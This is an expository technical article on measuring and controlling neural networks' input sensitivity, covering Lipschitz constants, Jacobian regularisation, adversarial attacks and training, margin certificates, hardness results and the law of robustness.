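# Lipschitz Margin Training and Jacobian Regularisation: Controlling How Sensitive a Neural Network Is to Its Input

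## How a network's sensitivity is defined and measured

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the change in output to the change in input. A small constant guarantees that a small change to any input has only a small effect on the output, while a large constant means that a small change has a large effect for at least one input. Lipschitz margin training and Jacobian regularisation both train a network to have low sensitivity. Lipschitz margin training lowers the correct answer's score relative to the others during training, by an amount proportional to a bound on the constant, so the loss is low only if the network scores the correct answer well above the rest. Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty on the network's derivatives with respect to its input.

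Sensitivity matters in practice because image classifiers fail under changes that nobody can see. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested a Swin Transformer, a type of image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It labelled 84% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% after an attack program altered the pictures, moving no colour value by more than 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

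Such an altered picture is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and they constructed one for every sample in every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the pictures hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, while a deliberate distortion with about a sixteenth of that spread left none correct. Average sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and most of the theory deals with the worst case.

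### Logits, margins and distances

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and its answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an input whose correct class is $y$, the margin is

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i .$$

The margin is positive when the network's answer is right and zero on the decision boundary. An attacker has to push it below zero, so the network's robustness depends on how large the margin is at the original input and how quickly it can fall as the input changes.

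How quickly a network's output changes with its input depends on how distance is measured, and two measures are common. The L2 norm of a change is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The two can disagree about which of two changes to an image is larger. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 1/255, which is invisible, gives a change with an L2 norm of 1.52 and an L∞ norm of 0.004. Shifting a single number from 0 to 1 gives a change of 1 under both norms, so the invisible change is larger under L2 but 255 times smaller under L∞.

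Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for L∞ because a sensible classifier should ignore differences smaller than the precision of the image file. They also explained why imperceptible changes add up. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with the number of inputs, even though the L∞ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. With 150,528 inputs, $\epsilon = 1/255$ and weights of average magnitude 0.01, the output changes by about 5.9.

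### Two derivatives that are easy to confuse

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, with one row per class and one column per input value. Multiplying $J(x)$ by a small change to $x$ gives approximately the resulting change in the logits. The spectral norm of $J(x)$, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the L2 length of an input change.

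The input gradient is something else: the derivative of the training loss, a single number, with respect to the input. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

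So the input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the Jacobian, with weights that depend on the network's confidence. When $p_y$ is close to 1, the weights are all close to zero, so the input gradient can be small even when the Jacobian is large.

The input gradient and the Jacobian can differ greatly in size even with two classes. If the margin at some input is 2, the input gradient is about 0.12 times the difference between the two rows of the Jacobian. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves every prediction unchanged and makes the Jacobian ten times larger, but the input gradient falls to about 0.00000002 times the original difference. A small input gradient can therefore come from a network that is flat around the input or from one with inflated logits. The second case is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead attacks and the network looks robust when it isn't.

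### The constant, global and local

For a function $f$ and a set $\Omega$ of inputs, Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, gives the definition

$$L(f, \Omega) = \sup_{x \neq x' \in \Omega} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert} ,$$

where the supremum is the smallest number that no ratio in the set exceeds. With $\Omega$ equal to the whole input space this is the global constant. With $\Omega$ a neighbourhood of one input it is a local constant, which is never larger than the global one and is often the more relevant of the two, since an attacker stays close to the original picture. (Mathematicians also speak of "locally Lipschitz" functions, meaning something weaker: that around every point *some* finite constant exists.) The global constant can be infinite. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the field, note that standard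 dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite constant over all inputs, though it has one on any bounded region.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two layers with ReLU, the activation function $\max(0, t)$. Exact algorithms exist for small networks, but their running time can grow exponentially. Larger networks require estimates, which fall into three families.

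### Three families of estimate

The zeroth-order estimate is the largest ratio of output difference to input difference over a chosen set of input pairs. Computing it requires running the network on both inputs of each pair, but no derivatives. Since the true constant is the supremum over *all* pairs, any finite selection yields a lower bound. How close that bound is to the true constant depends on which pairs are chosen, and $n$ images make about $n^2/2$ possible pairs.

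The first-order estimate relies on the fact that, for a Lipschitz continuous function on a convex domain, the supremum over pairs equals a supremum over single points:

$$L(f) = \sup_x \lVert J(x) \rVert_2 .$$

The output difference between two inputs is the accumulated effect of the Jacobian along the line that joins them. If the outputs differ by 5 times the distance between the inputs, the Jacobian norm must reach at least 5 somewhere on that line. In practice, researchers evaluate the norm at sampled points and keep the largest value, which is again a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, do this over the training set and warn against using the mean norm instead, because it can be far below the maximum. This gap matters for training methods, which usually penalise an average over a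 batch.

If the output is a single number, such as the loss or the difference between two logits, and the attacker's budget is set in L∞, the matching measure of sensitivity is the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. The CLEVER method, which Luo and colleagues describe, samples gradient norms around one input and fits an extreme-value distribution to them to estimate the local maximum. The estimate may be above or below the true maximum, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

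The layer-product bound ignores data altogether. If one layer stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two in sequence stretch them by at most $L_1 L_2$. A linear layer $Wx + b$ has as its L2 constant the spectral norm of $W$, because the shift $b$ cancels out of every difference. ReLU has slope 0 or 1 and hence constant 1. For a plain chain of linear layers with ReLU in between, then,

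$$L(f) \le \lVert W_1 \rVert_2 \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_2 \cdots \lVert W_K \rVert_2 .$$

This is an upper bound, valid for every input. Other architectures need small changes. A residual block, which adds its input back to its output, has a constant of at most one plus that of its inner part. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, contributes a factor of about 1.13 per layer. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the bound together with the first adversarial examples. For the eight layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, they computed values between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to roughly 790,000.

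Power iteration approximates the spectral norms with little computation. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by $W$ and then by the transpose of $W$, and repeats, rescaling the vector after each multiplication. The factor by which $W$ stretches the vector converges to the largest singular value, quickly if the second largest is much smaller. Every step is differentiable, so training can reduce the bound along with the loss.

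A network with one input and one output shows how the families differ. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 3).$$

This function is 0 for negative $x$, rises with slope 3 between 0 and 1, and stays at 3 after that. The Lipschitz constant of a piecewise linear function is its steepest slope, so the true constant here is 3.

The first layer multiplies $x$ by the weights $(3, 3)$, a matrix with spectral norm $3\sqrt{2}$. The second combines the two results with weights $(1, -1)$ and has spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$. The product of the norms is 6, twice the true value. Multiplying the norms assumes that the first layer stretches its input along the direction to which the second layer is most sensitive. Here the first layer stretches it along $(1, 1)$, a direction to which the second layer is insensitive.

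At $x = 1.2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and a first-order estimate at that point alone would give a sensitivity of 0. The difference quotient between 1.2 and 0.8 gives a better estimate. The outputs are 3 and 2.4, so the quotient is $0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5$, which averages the slope below 1 with the flat stretch above it. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is 3, and the first-order estimate is exact. Neither lower bound is better in general, and both depend on where they are computed.

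### Attacks, adversarial training and certificates

An attack searches for an adversarial example within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original input. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step, $x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss})$. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change of L∞ size $\epsilon$ could raise it more. Real losses are not linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the point back into the permitted region if it has left. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and $\epsilon$. It is an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

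PGD can fail for mundane reasons, such as a badly chosen step size or the vanishing cross-entropy gradient described above. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, to avoid these failures. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, only up to 5,000 queries to the network. An input counts as robust if all four fail. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by AutoAttack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard but finds evaluation at a single fixed $\epsilon$ brittle.

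Adversarial training turns the attack into a part of the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so PGD supplies an approximate answer: for each batch the procedure first searches for damaging versions of the inputs, then updates the weights to lower the loss on those versions, and starts afresh with the next batch. The price is computation. With three PGD steps, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count eight passes through the network per batch, against two in ordinary training. Adversarial training is the usual standard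 of comparison for the methods that penalise sensitivity directly, and most of these promise to be cheaper.

A certificate proves that no input change below a certain size can alter the network's answer, so no search for such a change is needed. If the correct class leads each other class $j$ by $z_y - z_j$, and $L_j$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that difference, then the smallest of the ratios $(z_y - z_j)/L_j$ is a certified radius, and no smaller change can alter the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. It can only underestimate true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack can overestimate it. The proof requires each $L_j$ to be a true upper bound. In the example above, if $f(x) - 1.5$ is the lead of one class over another, the decision boundary lies at $x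 = 0.5$. At $x = 1.2$ the lead is 1.5 and the boundary is 0.7 away. The true constant, 3, gives a radius of 0.5, and the layer product, 6, gives 0.25. Both radii are valid, though the second is smaller than necessary. The difference quotient, 1.5, is less than the true constant and would give an invalid radius of 1, which extends past the boundary.

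## What theory guarantees

### Why the steepest slope is the Lipschitz constant

The first-order estimate works because, on a convex domain, the largest ratio of output change to input change equals the largest Jacobian norm. To see why no ratio can exceed the largest norm, move from an input $x$ to another input $x'$ in a straight line and add up the output changes along the way:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \int_0^1 J\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,(x'-x)\,dt .$$

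At every point on the segment from $x$ to $x'$, the Jacobian stretches the step $x'-x$ by a factor of at most its norm, so the output changes by at most the largest norm on the segment times the distance. Conversely, from a point where the norm is close to its supremum, we can take a short step in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. As the step shrinks, the ratio of output change to step length approaches the norm at that point, so some ratios come arbitrarily close to the supremum.

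The domain has to be convex so that the line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, if a function is 0 on one interval and 1 on another, with a gap between them, its derivative is zero wherever it is defined, but the ratio of the change in output to the distance between a point in the first interval and a point in the second is positive. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) states the equality for any open set, but its proof also integrates along the line, so it needs convexity too. This requirement doesn't restrict robustness analysis, since the set of inputs within a given distance of a picture is always convex.

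*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) proves that on a closed, bounded, convex domain, the global Lipschitz constant equals the largest of the local ones, however small the neighbourhoods. This follows because we can cut the line between any two inputs into short pieces. If the ratio of output change to input change is at most $M$ on every piece, it is at most $M$ on the whole line.

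ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they have no Jacobian at the kinks where two linear pieces meet. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero, and the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over the differentiable points equals the Lipschitz constant. At a kink, Jordan and Dimakis replace the Jacobian with Clarke's generalised Jacobian, the set of all limits of Jacobians at nearby differentiable points, together with the weighted averages of those limits. For a single ReLU at zero, this set contains every slope from 0 to 1. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest of them, so including the kinks leaves the supremum unchanged.

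Software does not always follow this definition. The function $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 and so computes a slope of 2 at $x = 0$. A first-order estimate at that point would exceed the true constant and no longer be a lower bound. Such cases are rare, because Jordan and Dimakis proved that the weights for which this can happen have measure zero.

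### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Given the equality, finding the Lipschitz constant means maximising the norm of the Jacobian. In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off at a given input, and the Jacobian is $W_2 D W_1$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. With $h$ hidden units, there are up to $2^h$ on/off patterns to compare.

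Scaman and Virmaux proved NP-hardness with an even simpler network, with one output and all output weights equal to 1. Its Jacobian is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, and they chose the weights so that every on/off pattern occurs at some input. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest sum of any subset of these vectors. Finding it amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a known NP-hard problem, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP.

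Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. For L1 and L∞ distances, Jordan and Dimakis showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the NP-hardness result for two-layer networks to all the usual norms, and reports that for three-layer networks, approximation within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

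Having few inputs helps only if the network is also shallow. For a two-layer network with positive output weights, $n$ units and $d$ inputs, exact algorithms take on the order of $n^{d-1}$ steps, which is feasible for three inputs but not for an image. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds that these networks are hard even though they compute convex functions. Deep networks are hard even with a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) constructs such a network whose Lipschitz constant is a known multiple of the largest number of clauses in a logical formula that can be true at once. Even approximating that number within a factor of 22/21 is NP-hard.

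These results all concern the worst case and rely on networks constructed for the proofs. A trained network may be much easier to analyse. But a certificate has to use an upper bound, and any upper bound that a computer can produce quickly must be loose for some networks.

### The margin certificate

Let $L$ be an upper bound on the L2 Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of logits. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, which moves the correct logit $z_y$ by some amount $a$ and a competing logit $z_i$ by some amount $b$. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant,

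$$a^2 + b^2 \le \lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x) \rVert_2^2 \le L^2 \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 .$$

The lead of the correct class over class $i$ shrinks by at most $|a| + |b|$. Under the constraint above, this sum is largest when the two movements are equal in size, each $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sqrt{2}$, and the sum is then $\sqrt{2}\,L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The same limit holds for every competitor, so it makes no difference if the runner-up after the attack is a different class from the runner-up before it. The margin at $x+\delta$ is therefore at least the margin at $x$ minus $\sqrt{2}\,L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and no change smaller than

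$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter a correct prediction. With a margin of 2 and $L = 10$, the certified radius is 0.14.

The factor is $\sqrt{2}$ because $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ bounds the Euclidean norm of the two logits' changes taken together. If an attacker could lower the correct logit and raise a competitor by the full $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ each, the factor would be 2. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the certificate in this form and turned the inequality into a training objective. Scaling up the logits can't improve the certificate, because multiplying them all by ten multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. The size of the input gradient, however, does change when the logits are rescaled.

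Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that is usually tighter. Most classifiers end in a linear layer with one row of weights $w_i$ per class. If $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, then the lead of class $y$ over class $i$ has a constant of at most $L_{\text{sub}} \lVert w_y - w_i \rVert_2$, and the certified radius is the smallest value of

$$\frac{z_y - z_i}{L_{\text{sub}}\,\lVert w_y - w_i \rVert_2}$$

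over all competitors $i$. To see the gain, take two classes with rows $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. The spectral norm of the last layer is $10\sqrt{2}$, so the first certificate divides the margin by $\sqrt{2} \cdot 10\sqrt{2} = 20$ times $L_{\text{sub}}$. The difference between the rows is $(0, 2)$, with length 2, so the second certificate divides by only 2 times $L_{\text{sub}}$ and certifies a radius ten times larger. The large first entries raise or lower both logits together and never change the lead. The second version is never worse than the first when the bound $L$ is itself the product of $L_{\text{sub}}$ and the last layer's spectral norm.

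Both versions use a global constant, which is wasteful. A good classifier should be nearly flat within each class and change steeply between classes, and its global constant is set by the steep zones even for inputs that lie far from them. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already proved a local guarantee. For an input $x$ with predicted class $c$, and with $B(x,R)$ for the ball of radius $R$ around $x$, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

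$$\max_{R>0}\; \min\left\{\; \min_{j \neq c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{\max_{x' \in B(x,R)} \lVert \nabla z_c(x') - \nabla z_j(x') \rVert_2},\;\; R \;\right\}.$$

The denominator is the local Lipschitz constant of the lead. The guarantee cannot extend beyond the ball's radius $R$, because the slopes outside the ball are unknown. Enlarging the ball raises this limit but may also include steeper slopes, which increase the denominator, so the formula uses the $R$ that gives the largest guarantee.

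The function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$ from the previous section shows the difference. As before, let $f(x) - 1.5$ be the lead of one class over another, so the decision boundary is at $x = 0.5$. At $x = 3$ the lead is 1.5, and the global constant of 3 certifies a radius of 0.5. But the function is constant for $x \ge 1$, which includes the whole ball of radius 2 around $x = 3$, so the local guarantee is 2. The true distance to the boundary is 2.5.

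For linear classifiers the local guarantee is exact. In experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, Hein and Andriushchenko found local bounds up to eight times smaller than those from global constants. Their formula for the maximum over the ball covers only one hidden layer, and they warned that the computation grows rapidly with depth. Their theorem also assumes a differentiable network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CLEVER, extended the theorem to ReLU networks by using one-sided slopes at the kinks.

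### What the gradient at one point predicts

Computing a derivative at the input itself is much cheaper than bounding slopes over a whole ball. Write $g$ for the input gradient. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\mathrm{loss}(x + \delta) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + g \cdot \delta .$$

The attacker wants to make $g \cdot \delta$ as large as possible with a change of size at most $\epsilon$. The largest value of $g \cdot \delta$ over all changes of size 1 is by definition the dual norm of $g$, written $\lVert g \rVert_*$, so

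$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert_* .$$

If the attacker's budget is measured in L2, the best change points along $g$, and the dual norm is also L2. If it is measured in L∞, the best change is the FGSM step, and the dual norm is L1. For $g = (3, -4)$, the loss rises by about $5\epsilon$ in the first case and $7\epsilon$ in the second. In general, the dual of the L$p$ norm is the L$q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and the same pairing extends the guarantee of Hein and Andriushchenko beyond L2.

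*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula to show that the effect of an L∞ attack on a linear unit with $n$ inputs grows as $\sqrt{n}$, because in practice the typical size of initial weights falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This corrects the account of Goodfellow and colleagues, who held the average weight fixed and so found growth in proportion to $n$. The paper proves $\sqrt{n}$ growth for the L1 norm of the gradient at initialisation, for a wide class of architectures.

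They also used the formula to connect gradient regularisation with adversarial training. Suppose half the training loss comes from the original pictures and half from copies altered by an attack of size $\epsilon$. To first order, this is the same as adding $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\lVert g \rVert_*$ to the ordinary loss. Gradient regularisation is thus adversarial training with the attack replaced by its linear approximation.

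The accuracy of the approximation depends on curvature. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. If the spectral norm of $H$ is at most $\kappa$ everywhere within L2 distance $\epsilon$ of the input, the first-order formula is off by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\epsilon^2$. With a gradient norm of 0.1, $\kappa = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives a rise of 0.05 in the loss, but the error could be as large as 12.5.

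Nothing forces the curvature to be small where the gradient is. Consider a network with one input whose margin is

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 1).$$

At $x = 0$ the margin is 1 and the slope is exactly zero, so the first-order formula predicts that an attack has no effect. But the margin starts to fall at $x = 0.01$, reaches zero at $x = 0.02$, and is $-1$ at $x = 0.03$. The Lipschitz constant of the margin is 100, which gives a correct certified radius of 0.01. The Hessian at $x = 0$ does not reveal the drop either, because the logits of a piecewise linear network bend only at the kinks.

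A small gradient at a point does not limit how much the function can change farther away. A guarantee needs either a bound on the gradient throughout the ball around the point, that is, a local Lipschitz constant, or the gradient at the centre plus a bound on curvature. Some later training methods penalise curvature directly. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) was an early attempt to include the second-order term, but it approximates the Hessian by the product of the gradient with its own transpose. The second-order term then becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lVert g \rVert_2^2$, which vanishes whenever the gradient does, so it misses the case where the gradient is small but the curvature is large.

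Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms can dominate at finite distances, although the first-order term dominated in their experiments. That result describes the networks they tested, and training can produce networks where it fails. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes such a case, called catastrophic overfitting, in adversarial training with single-step attacks. The loss surface becomes highly curved, and a single step along the gradient no longer finds the worst nearby input.

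### A bound for Jacobian regularisation

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, extended the first-order argument from the input gradient to the Jacobian. Under cross-entropy, the input gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. The weight vector is longest when the network is certain of a wrong answer. It then has one entry of $+1$, one of $-1$ and zeros elsewhere, so its length is $\sqrt{2}$. The length of the input gradient is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the Jacobian's norm.

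For an L2 attack of size $\epsilon$, they combine this with the inequality $a \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a^2)$ to get

$$\mathrm{loss}(x) + g\cdot\delta \;\le\; \mathrm{loss}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon + \epsilon\,\lVert J(x) \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all entries. This is at least the square of the spectral norm and much easier to compute. For an L∞ attack the extra term is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The right-hand side is a Jacobian-regularised loss, so training that lowers it also lowers a ceiling on the first-order adversarial loss.

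The left-hand side of the bound is only the linear approximation to the adversarial loss, so the true adversarial loss can exceed the bound by whatever the curvature contributes. In the example with the margin $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(100x-1)$, the Jacobian at $x = 0$ is zero and the bound is far too low. Wu and Li also multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor $\lambda$, because the full penalty may be too strong in practice, and with $\lambda$ below 1 even the first-order bound is no longer guaranteed. Their argument does support penalising the Jacobian rather than the input gradient, which, as they point out, can be small merely because the loss is small.

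Their second result concerns unseen data. With probability at least $1 - \eta$, the average regularised loss on new inputs is at most

$$\text{average on the } n \text{ training inputs} \;+\; 2\mathcal{R} \;+\; 3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of the networks under consideration can match random plus and minus signs. $C$ is the largest value the regularised loss can take. The theorem assumes that the ordinary loss and the Jacobian norm are bounded, and that the activation function has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps zero to zero. With 60,000 training inputs and $\eta = 0.05$, the last term is about $0.017\,C$, so the complexity term usually matters more.

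Standard theory requires the set of candidate networks to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Wu and Li's set depends on the data because it consists of networks with a small average Jacobian on the training inputs, but they argue that the proof can treat it as fixed. Even if that step is valid, the bound guarantees only that a low *regularised* loss carries over from training data to new data, and does not bound the adversarial loss itself.

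### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones, and several researchers have argued that this price is unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, showed that it is not, provided the classes are far enough apart. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For such a distribution, give each class $i$ the score

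$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i),$$

where the distance is to the nearest member of the class, and predict the class with the lowest score. Moving the input by some distance changes its distance to any class by no more than that, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. An input from class $y$ has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. After a change of size $r$, its own score is at most 1 and the others are still at least 1. Every change smaller than $r$ therefore leaves the prediction correct, and the classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs either.

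Yang and colleagues then measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training pictures | Smallest distance between training pictures | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
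| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The theorem requires a distance of at least twice the attack size. Every dataset meets this condition, SVHN by the smallest factor. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 examples, two of which are copies of the same picture with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also contains a few duplicates and noisy pictures.

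The theorem proves that a classifier exists but doesn't show how to learn it from a sample. The classifier needs the distance to every possible member of each class, including pictures that nobody has taken. The measurements cover finite datasets, so they can't exclude closer pairs elsewhere in the distribution. Still, they weaken one well-known argument, discussed by Yang and colleagues, that a trade-off is inevitable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier has low robust accuracy. The inputs of its classes come from overlapping Gaussian distributions, so the classes are not separated, unlike those in the benchmark datasets.

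### The law of robustness

The separated-data theorem puts no limit on the size of the classifier. A different line of theory asks how many parameters a network needs in order to fit its training data smoothly. As Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, recounts, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units that fits $n$ noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$. Bubeck and Sellke then proved a general law. For a network with $p$ parameters and $d$ inputs, up to logarithmic factors,

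$$L \gtrsim \varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the squared training error lies below the noise level of the labels.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. It assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, as high-dimensional Gaussian and spherical data do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of the inputs. Such a function matches $n$ random labels with a probability of only about $e^{-nd\varepsilon^2/L^2}$. A class of networks with $p$ parameters contains about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms. For one of them to match the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd\varepsilon^2/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

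A network can therefore fit noisy labels with a modest Lipschitz constant only if it has about $nd$ parameters, although $n$ can be enough just to fit them. For MNIST, with 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels, $nd$ is 47 million. This is only a guide, because the law does not specify the constant factors and real pictures may not satisfy isoperimetry. The law applies only when the labels are noisy and the network's training error is below the noise level, so it does not cover the cleanly separated classes of Yang and colleagues.

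The counting works only if the weights are bounded, because unbounded weights allow infinitely many different functions. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. For two layers, Shmalo removed the restriction in July 2026, proving the original conjecture for ReLU and every other piecewise linear activation, up to one logarithmic factor. Each hidden unit creates a kink along its own hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the whole function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slope can jump by at most $2L$ at any kink, so a smooth function has small kinks however large its weights are. This let Shmalo count functions instead of weights. In high dimensions, with well-separated inputs, he also gives a network with $2n$ hidden units that fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$. About one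 hidden unit per training example is therefore necessary, up to the logarithm, and nearly sufficient.

These theorems apply to networks that output a single number. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classifiers, with the same order of parameters, $nd$. A smaller classifier that fits its training data must have either scores with a large Lipschitz constant or low average confidence in its predictions. This result is the theoretical counterpart of the margin certificate, where the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant determines the radius.

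Fitting the training data smoothly is still not the same as being robust on new data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection as an open problem, which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up. Their starting point is a short inequality. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$ and mean squared training error $E$, then its training error under attacks of size $\rho$ is at most $(\sqrt{E} + L\rho)^2$. On new data the error cannot fall below the noise level $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

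$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{E} + L\rho\big)^2 .$$

For a network that fits noisy labels perfectly, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.96. Such a network looks robust on its training data because it is smooth, but this apparent robustness is almost no evidence of how it performs on new data.

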